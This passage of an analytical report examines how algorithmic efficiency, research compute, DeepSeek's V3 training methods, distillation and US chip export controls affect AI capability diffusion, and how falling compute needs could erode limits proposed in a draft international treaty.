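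Small experiments can mislead, too. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many new methods "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted by Epoch AI). A method can also fail at small scale but work at large scale. Training a model to reason step by step would probably have achieved little with a model as weak as GPT-2, so a researcher limited to such models might have dropped the idea.

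### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

If researchers can replace experiments with careful thought, a developer with few chips can hire more people. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this is possible. They used a standard formula from economics:

research effort = (γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

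Here K is research compute, L is labor and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labor can replace each other. They are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

Suppose compute and labor have equal weight and a government cuts a developer's research compute by 90%. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, is 2.58, research effort falls to 46% of its earlier level, and the developer can restore it with 2.5 times as many researchers. If σ is close to zero, effort falls to 10% and no number of researchers can restore it.

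Both values come from Whitfill and Wu's results. They collected 27 company-years of data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated σ from how much the companies' compute per employee rose as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The first version of their model gave a σ of 2.58.

The second version assumes that research depends on how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. It therefore divides research compute by training compute, and it estimates σ at −0.10. σ cannot meaningfully be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

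The two versions give different results because they use different prices for research compute. Over the decade, the price of an operation fell sharply relative to wages and companies bought far more compute per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for researchers. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that one experiment at that scale became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies still put a growing share of their spending into compute, as one would expect if researchers need such experiments.

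The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, which makes the number of large experiments constant in the second version. That version's estimate then depends on whether companies with the same training compute employed fewer people when wages were higher relative to compute prices, which is a very indirect test. The first version's estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data. It fell to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward and to 0.89 with a different measure of compute prices.

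The compute needed probably also depends on the method. Engineers can test an exact kernel on a few chips, but the advantage of Chinchilla's split between model size and training data was barely visible below 10^20 FLOP.

Under the second version, a cap that reduced the compute for training runs and experiments by the same factor wouldn't slow research, because the number of experiments near the size of the largest model wouldn't change. Research would slow only if the cap reduced research compute more than training compute. This ignores methods whose benefits appear only at sizes that the cap rules out.

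### How much compute goes to experiments

Developers' spending suggests they consider experiments very valuable. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared three companies' total spending on research and development (R&D) compute with the estimated cost of the runs that produced their released models.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
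|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Chips are idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending reported here.

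The OpenAI figure relies on press reports about investor documents and on rough estimates of each model's cost. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive model, Epoch AI assumed that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even at the top of all three ranges, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute spending.

These figures also cast doubt on Whitfill and Wu's assumption about research compute. They assumed a ratio of research to training compute of one to three, based on a report of how OpenAI divided its spending, but much of what OpenAI called training was probably not for final runs. If final runs were about a tenth of the total, everything else was about nine times as large, not a third as large. A constant error in the ratio would not affect their estimates of σ, but a change in the true ratio would. It does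 seem to have changed, since OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

A developer that copies proven methods can skip many of these experiments, so limits on compute would slow the discovery of new methods more than their spread. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to put a larger share of their compute into final runs because they can copy methods. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share would also be about 12% without its video models, so the three companies provide little evidence either way.

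### When AI systems do the research

AI agents make research labor more plentiful, so compute could become the scarcer input. OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday in mid-August 2026, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot, so the agents may not be the only cause. The company calls compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

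The agents are much better at some parts of the work than others. According to OpenAI's November figures, they complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Anthropic's own AI leads 26% of the company's R&D work, according to Campbell (2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

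METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, as AP (2026) reported in November. Outsiders can't fully check this finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

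METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

This corresponds to σ = 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If its research compute also grew fourfold in a year, the formula would give a 1.9-fold speed-up from compute alone. The true contribution is probably smaller, since much of the new compute may have gone to serving customers.

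In the same formula, cutting research compute by 90% would slow progress to 35% of its earlier rate, and a developer would need 6.6 times as much labor to compensate. Agents could conceivably provide that much labor, so a cap might delay progress without stopping it. But the exponents are assumptions, and agents would help much less if σ were lower. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, even an unlimited number of agents could only double research effort.

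Agents also run on chips, so a cap on all compute would limit research labor as well as experiments. But better methods let the same chips run more agents, which could find further improvements. Whitfill and Wu consider a runaway loop of this kind plausible if σ is above 1 and fairly implausible if it is below 1. Agents can also use a lot of compute on small improvements. Prime Intellect's two-week search in the speedrun used about 30 times as many chip-hours as the experiments in the FlashAttention paper would take on H100s.

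Restricting one model may have little effect on the total amount of research. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security for its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, compute for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. To slow the search for better methods, a limit would have to cover all research compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes such a limit, which would move chips from capabilities research to other uses.

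## Developers working under chip export controls

Chinese AI companies provide the closest thing to a real test of how far better methods can replace hardware. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which AI chips these companies can buy, yet several have released models that come close to the best American ones. The best-documented case is DeepSeek, whose V3 model took about a tenth as many chip-hours to train as Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

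### What the controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, announced the first controls on October 7, 2022. They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The think tank CSIS argues in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that the controls' real target is the computing power that advanced AI needs.

The 2022 rule applied to chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. NVIDIA therefore designed the H800 for China, with the H100's peak speed in AI training but less than half its link speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) banned the H800 a year later. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have also needed a license for advanced chips at their foreign offices. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that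 this requirement is still in force.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) partly relaxed the rules in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. BIS reviews exports to China case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits per operation. The H100 and its successor, the H200, have a TPP of about 15,800 and the B200 has 36,000, so the limit falls between the two generations. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, and an independent laboratory has to test samples. BIS presumes it will deny all other applications.

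Few chips have shipped under this policy. NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the third quarter of 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips.

A second change tightened the controls. Chinese companies could legally rent American chips in foreign data centers, and in November the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule against this in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. They also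 need one for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company.

The 12-million threshold equals about 760 H100s. At the pace DeepSeek achieved, that many chips could train a model like V3 in about five months. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year. If so, a year later the same chips could train a model that matches V3 in about two weeks. The limit applies to each data center or group of linked data centers, so a company could perhaps rent smaller amounts of compute from several unconnected providers. This would be of little use for one large training run but would work well for many separate experiments.

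### How DeepSeek trained V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using 2,048 H800 GPUs. Three of the methods in the report relate to what the export controls restricted.

The first is compressed attention. While a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. With 128 heads of size 128, this usually takes 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek's model instead stores a vector of 512 numbers, from which it reconstructs the keys and values for every head, plus 64 numbers for the token's position, which cuts the memory by a factor of 57. The saving matters mostly when people use the model. In training, DeepSeek applied similar compression to the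 queries to save memory, but this does little to reduce the number of operations.

Mixture of experts saved most of the operations. Each token passes through one shared expert and eight of 256 others. To keep the load even, DeepSeek adds a small positive or negative adjustment to the score used to select each expert, and lowers the adjustment when that expert is overloaded. The chosen experts often sit on different servers, so data has to move between them. Without countermeasures, this would have taken about as long as the computing.

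DeepSeek's engineers hid most of the delay from moving data between chips. Their scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs two batches so that a chip computes on one while data for the other is in transit. Each token goes to at most four servers because links between servers carry 50 gigabytes per second, compared with 160 for links within a server. Handling this traffic occupies 20 of each chip's 132 processors, or 15%.

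DeepSeek also did most matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers (FP8). Groups of 128 numbers share a scaling factor, so one extreme value doesn't spoil the precision of a whole matrix. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of almost 2% in a test. The engineers therefore moved the partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 terms. In trial runs on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. By the conversion used earlier for 4-bit recipes, this difference is equivalent to at most about 5% of the training compute.

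### Why eleven times fewer chip-hours is not an efficiency gain of eleven

Meta reports 30.84 million H100 hours for Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times DeepSeek's 2.788 million H800 hours. The rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token helps to explain the difference:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
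| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million |
| Average speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | About 330 | About 340 |

The operations differ by almost the same factor as the chip-hours, so on average DeepSeek's chips worked no faster than Meta's, even though 8-bit arithmetic doubles the H800's peak speed. The elaborate engineering seems to have offset the costs of a design that needs a lot of communication, and the saving itself came from computing less per token. (The match is approximate, partly because the rule leaves out DeepSeek's extra training objective of predicting more than one token ahead.)

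Much of the compute saving comes from mixture of experts, a method that was available to everyone. In the controlled comparison by Tian and colleagues, a mixture-of-experts model matched a dense one with about a seventh of the compute. If V3 gained as much, all its other improvements together account for less than a factor of two. Meta had deliberately chosen a dense design, which makes its model an easy baseline to beat. It switched to mixture of experts in the next generation, Llama 4.

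The two models also differ in quality. DeepSeek reports that V3 outperformed all other open models and scored 88.5% on MMLU, so in this respect the ratio understates V3's advantage.

The chip-hour count also covers only the final run. At a rental price of $2 per hour, it gives the famous figure of $5.576 million. According to the report, this excludes earlier research and small-scale experiments. After the main run, V3 also learned to reason from the outputs of one of DeepSeek's R1 models. DeepSeek counts just 5,000 chip-hours for all of this later training, which probably excludes the training of the R1 model.

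DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Hopper chips of various kinds. If so, training V3 used less than 1% of the chip-hours those chips could provide in a year.

### DeepSeek's later models and Huawei's chips

For some time after V3, DeepSeek did not do a much larger training run. V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP or about that, according to Scher's data, only 15% more than V3. The company improved its models mainly through further training and changes to attention. Its *DeepSeek-V3.2* paper, from December 2025, says that the model has less world knowledge than leading proprietary models because it was trained with fewer total FLOP, and that the company planned to use more compute.

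The 2026 models run partly on Chinese hardware. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. That claim is about answering users' requests, and training is harder to move to Chinese chips because thousands of them have to work together for weeks and a software fault can stop them all. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips for at least a few years when they can get them, and to accept higher costs when they can't.

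Other companies say they have gone further. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible, along with leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng about Huawei's systems. Even if correct, the claim does not establish how many chip-hours the run would have taken on NVIDIA hardware. The ratio between the chip-hours needed on domestic and NVIDIA hardware determines how much the controls hinder a developer.

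### Did scarcity produce the efficiency?

One view is that the controls backfired because they forced companies that could not buy enough chips to do more with each one, and gave Huawei a protected market. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the shift in available hardware to compute-efficient training methods and to the recent wave of open models. In Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive claims that Chinese chip firms have largely overcome the American restrictions, though Huawei benefits if customers believe this.

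V3 supports this view only in part. Slower links make it inefficient to split each layer's calculations across chips, and DeepSeek avoided that technique. But the worst bottleneck V3 describes was between servers, where 50 gigabytes per second per chip was also standard in H100 clusters. A company limited mainly by communication speed would also have had reason to avoid mixture of experts, which needs more communication. A general shortage of chips better explains why DeepSeek used it, although a company with plenty of chips would also want to cut its operations by 85%.

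Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the opposite case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He starts from the fourfold yearly improvement in efficiency mentioned earlier. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before the essay, so by then a similar model should have been three to four times cheaper to train. Amodei considers V3 about a factor of two worse on the scaling curve, which brings the expected saving to about eightfold. Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 to $50 million, V3 was four to nine times cheaper, about what the trend predicts.

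This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact rate. With a threefold yearly reduction, the expected saving would still be about sixfold. However, the factor of two for quality is a guess, and Amodei runs a direct competitor of DeepSeek that wants strict export controls. Even if the saving only matched the trend, the chip shortage could have caused it, since DeepSeek might otherwise have fallen behind the trend.

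Amodei also argues that companies with more chips will adopt the same methods and use the savings to train better models, so efficiency does not reduce the value of hardware. Methods seem to spread in both directions. DeepSeek published its recipe, Meta moved to mixture of experts, and the Chinese developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 used Muon, which came from a public contest. The next section covers models of who gains more from such exchanges.

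Amodei's argument about enforcement looks weaker now. He argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion worth of chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between NVIDIA and Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington. Some of those chips may have gone to China. If a large share did, smuggling or rerouting has worked on a scale that Amodei considered unlikely.

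### A short lag and a large hardware gap

In early 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei judged DeepSeek's V3 to be level with American models 7 to 10 months older. In *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the think tank RAND expected the gap to close within the year, while the American lead in total computing power remained. Late that year, the best Chinese models were still some months behind. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

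The difference in hardware is much larger. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) analyzes a site in Inner Mongolia that is among China's largest. The data center has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than NVIDIA, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

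High-bandwidth memory is the tightest constraint on Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much of it as Huawei to build into chips in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, however, NVIDIA's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from almost 3-fold to 9-fold. On these figures, NVIDIA's lead in total compute would only halve, from roughly 200-fold in 2026 to 100-fold in 2028, despite a large improvement in China's memory supply.

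Imports could increase China's AI computing power much faster than domestic production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. NVIDIA's third-quarter sales correspond to about 80,000 chips, less than 3% of that number.

Chinese developers describe a shortage of computing power. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations in January. One of them, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20%. Lin said that serving customers used most of his team's computing power, whereas OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Such companies have an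 interest in cheaper access to American chips, but DeepSeek's statement about training FLOP also suggests a shortage.

Algorithmic progress may partly explain why the lag is only months despite such a gap in compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a developer with a quarter of the leader's compute catches up with the leader's current model in about seven months. With a fourteenth of the compute, the ratio between the two data centers, it would need about 14 months. The observed lag is shorter, perhaps because Chinese developers have more compute than their largest domestic sites suggest, or because they catch up faster than tenfold progress implies. At the 60-fold rate from Scher's analysis, a fourteenth of the compute would mean a lag of about eight months.

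Rented chips could account for some of this. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains that researchers have a fairly good idea of how many chips China makes and imports but don't know how many its companies use through the cloud. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that cloud providers should have to identify their customers, because otherwise the US government can't tell how many chips Chinese companies are renting either.

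### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from the training compute of someone else's model. In its original form, a small model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a large one assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders can rarely see those probabilities, so they use a simpler version:

1. They send the stronger model a large number of questions, for example in mathematics or programming.
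2. They collect the answers, including intermediate reasoning where it is visible, and discard those that fail a check.
3. They train their own model to predict the remaining text, token by token, as in ordinary training.

This takes very little compute. A million answers of 4,000 tokens each total 4 billion tokens. Training the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section on them would take 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.03% of the compute for its main run. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost $40,000. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the expensive part, finding out how to produce good answers.

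Export controls on chips do not prevent this. The November 2026 rule restricts access to hardware and abolished an earlier export classification for AI model weights (the trained parameters).

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters (November 2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed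 the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

No public evidence establishes how much distillation contributed to V3's performance. V3 needed so few operations per token because of its design, but distillation could explain part of the performance that DeepSeek got from those operations. Amodei deliberately excludes this possibility from his calculation by taking DeepSeek's account of its training at face value. The uncertainty is greater for later models because developers now gain more from the training stages where distillation is most useful.

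How Chinese companies keep up affects what the controls can achieve. If they do so mainly by developing better methods themselves, they could in principle take the lead. If they depend on training on the outputs of American models, they will tend to stay a few months behind, and American companies could lengthen the lag by detecting mass queries or hiding their models' reasoning.

### No comparison group

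Nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done without export controls. With more chips, it might have trained a better model or wasted them by copying Meta's dense design. The example is also subject to selection bias, because V3 became famous for succeeding, while Chinese companies that gave up on large models for lack of chips published no technical reports.

Timing also complicates the comparison. NVIDIA could legally sell the H800 in China until October 2023, so V3 shows what DeepSeek could do under the first version of the rules, which had loopholes. Amodei thinks most of the company's chips were models that were still legal, chips bought before they were banned, and probably some smuggled H100s. Controls limit new purchases, so their full effect appears only when competitors have replaced their old chips and a company under controls has not.

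The repeated rule changes partly substitute for a comparison group. Chinese companies received licensed H200s in 2026 and then stopped receiving them, and the limit on rented chips followed in November. If hardware is holding these companies back, the lag should grow once models trained after these changes appear. But American companies could tighten their defenses against distillation in the same months, which could also lengthen the lag.

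## Models of who gains when training gets cheaper

Cheaper training helps both a laboratory with a thousand chips and a company with a hundred thousand. In a simple model from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), the largest developers can stay as far ahead as before while last year's capabilities come within reach of many others. Falling training costs can therefore defeat hardware controls meant to keep a capability rare while leaving intact those meant to preserve a lead.

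### The access and performance effects

In the model, money buys operations and operations buy performance. A developer that spends i dollars on a training run gets

performance = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h converts dollars into FLOP and f_a converts FLOP into performance. Better chips raise f_h and better methods raise f_a, with two effects:

- The access effect: a given level of performance takes less money each year, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
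- The performance effect: a given budget buys more performance each year, so the developers with the largest budgets can go further than before.

In a simple example, three developers' largest training runs use 10^26, 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP, and a dangerous capability would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. If the compute required falls tenfold a year, the largest developer can reach the capability after one year, the middle one after three and the smallest after five. By then, the largest can train a model that would take 10^31 FLOP with today's methods, and it still has 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest.

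The largest developer has kept its full relative lead, but three developers now have the capability instead of one. Whether the lead or the number of developers matters more depends on the danger. In a contest between two militaries, the stronger model may decide the outcome, so the ratio of compute matters. If the danger is that someone will use a model to design a pathogen, each additional developer adds risk, however good the best model is. Export controls that hold a rival to a tenth of the leader's compute can preserve a lead for as long as that ratio lasts, but they only delay when the rival reaches any particular capability.

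Pilz and colleagues also consider whether the strongest models could protect people from weaker ones. A company that develops hacking abilities first could use those abilities to find and fix software flaws before others exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets new methods at once and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. In reality, leading companies increase their budgets fastest and keep many of their methods secret, which widens their lead. They also sell access to their models and sometimes publish the weights, and the weights may also be stolen, so a capability can spread much faster than training costs fall.

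A follower falls further behind if only the leader's compute budget grows. Suppose the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year while the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold. The leader's effective compute then grows by a factor of 50 each year, and that of a follower with constant compute by a factor of 10. The follower needs ln 50 / ln 10 ≈ 1.7 years to match each year of the leader's progress, so the time it needs to reach the leader's current level grows by 0.7 years every year. If the compute requirement falls only threefold a year, this lag grows by about 1.5 years every year. Faster algorithmic progress therefore slows the growth of the follower's lag, even when everyone gets the same methods.

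### Does the lead last?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even growing budgets can't preserve the lead, because returns to compute diminish. They use a version of the Chinchilla scaling law,

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155),

where C is training compute in FLOP, adjusted for better methods. Two developers start with $1,000 each, or about 10^20 FLOP. One keeps the same budget forever and the other increases it 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit from methods that improve 2.8-fold a year and chips that improve 1.4-fold.

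With these numbers, the gap in loss grows to about 0.20 in a little over three years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty, as both models approach 1.7, the loss that no model can go below. The timing depends heavily on the scaling law. With the much flatter law of Kaplan and colleagues, the gap peaks only after about ten years.

A small gap in loss can still matter a great deal. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026), whose authors include all three from the earlier paper, shows that whether the two developers converge depends on how capability is measured. If the measure has an upper limit, such as a test score of 100%, they always converge. If it has no limit, the gap persists unless the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

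Suppose one model makes an error in 1% of steps and another in 0.1%. Their accuracy differs by only 0.9 percentage points, but on a task where 100 steps must all succeed, the first finishes 37% of the time and the second 90%. Under Fogelson and colleagues' assumptions, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute, whether the error rate is high or low. If one developer's compute grows faster than another's, the ratio between their models' error rates therefore keeps growing, even when their test scores barely differ.

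The choice of measure matters less for the spread of dangerous capabilities. If a certain level of performance is enough to help someone make a weapon, a developer with a constant budget eventually reaches that level on either measure, as long as its methods and chips keep improving. The measure mainly affects whether the leader still has a useful advantage by then, for instance in defense.

### How fast a limit erodes

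The time until a capability needs only a given amount of compute is

years = log(compute needed today ÷ compute needed later) ÷ log(yearly reduction).

The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today, which is what about 32,000 H100s can do in three months at 40% utilization. The four rates are estimates from earlier sections: the gain for models of GPT-2's size, the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, Ho's best guess from 2026, and the rate in the title of Scher's post on catch-up progress.

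| Yearly reduction | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 4.9 years | 9.8 years | 24.5 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 10.5 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years | 2.8 years |

A 10^25 FLOP training run takes about 3,200 H100s for three months, well below the roughly 10,000 that satellites can reliably detect. A 10^24 FLOP run takes about 320 H100s for the same period. One H100 can do 10^21 FLOP in a month, so controls on data centers could not prevent a training run of that size.

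The 60-fold rate may be too high, since the median in the same analysis was 16-fold. The last column is even more speculative. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 FLOP produces a model with about 900 billion parameters, and a run of 10^21 FLOP produces one with about 3 billion. The capability would have to fit into a model 300 times smaller. That may be possible for a narrow skill but seems less plausible for one that requires broad knowledge. DeepSeek, for example, blamed gaps in its model's knowledge on limited training compute.

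Training costs fall faster than the number of operations required because chips improve too. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year and the number required falls threefold, the cost falls 4.2-fold a year. A tenfold reduction in cost then takes 1.6 years, instead of the 2.1 years it would take if operations per dollar stayed constant.

### Why one constant rate misleads

The table applies the same proportional compute saving at every scale, but some important methods help large training runs far more than small ones. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. Suppose a new method behaves the same way and cuts the compute needed for a capability from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. This tenfold gain would shrink to about fourfold in a run of 10^24 FLOP, 1.7-fold at 10^23 and 0.7-fold at 10^22, where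 the older method would be better. The new method would help a developer with 3,200 chips reach the capability but would not help someone with a single chip.

This is hard to see in historical averages because training runs grew throughout the period. Forethought contrasts two estimates for 2017 to 2025, probably from an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues on the origin of algorithmic progress. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency improved 21,400-fold, or 3.5-fold a year. In runs held at 10^18 FLOP, it improved only 155-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. A tenfold reduction in required compute takes 1.8 years at the higher rate and 3.7 years at the lower one. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the transformer, which was a one-time change.

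But these estimates cover only loss in the main training run. Strict data selection seems to help most when compute is scarce, and distillation lets small developers benefit from large developers' compute. Both could make the compute requirement fall faster for small developers than the 1.9-fold rate implies.

### Which gains weaken which controls

Methods also differ in the resources they save, and therefore in the controls they weaken.

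| Method | Operations | Chip-hours | Memory | Controls it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused attention kernel | Same | Fewer | Less | Export controls, cluster monitoring |
| Data selection | Fewer | Fewer | Often less | FLOP thresholds, export controls, cluster monitoring |
| Mixture of experts | Fewer | Fewer | More | FLOP thresholds, and export controls to some extent |
| Distillation | Fewer | Fewer | Less | All of these |
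| Training across several sites | Same or more | Same or more | Less per site | Cluster monitoring |

A fused kernel saves memory by not storing the attention weights, but it doesn't shrink the parameters or the optimizer's data.

Data selection can save all three resources if the developer also trains a smaller model. With a compute-equivalent gain of 4 and 20 tokens per parameter, a developer can halve both parameters and tokens. At 16 bytes per parameter, the memory requirement also halves. If the developer keeps the model the same size and only shortens training, the memory requirement stays the same.

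The entries for distillation leave out the stronger model's training. Low-precision training, like a fused kernel, saves chip-hours but not operations.

### A treaty that would also restrict research

Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that continued algorithmic progress could leave governments unable to restrain AI development, even if they later agree that they should. As training a given model takes less compute, governments would have to keep lowering any limit on training compute. Eventually, developers could train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. If a single consumer GPU were enough, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

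The argument focuses on training because a finished model is much harder to control. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a few. The weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted the treaty on which this argument builds. Barnett is one of its co-authors. They believe that AI far beyond human ability at all cognitive tasks could cause human extinction. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that enforces three main limits:

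- Nobody may use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. For further training of existing models, the limit is 10^23.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a declared and monitored facility.

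Using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. People with unmonitored chips could therefore train small models, but training a forbidden one would take impractically long.

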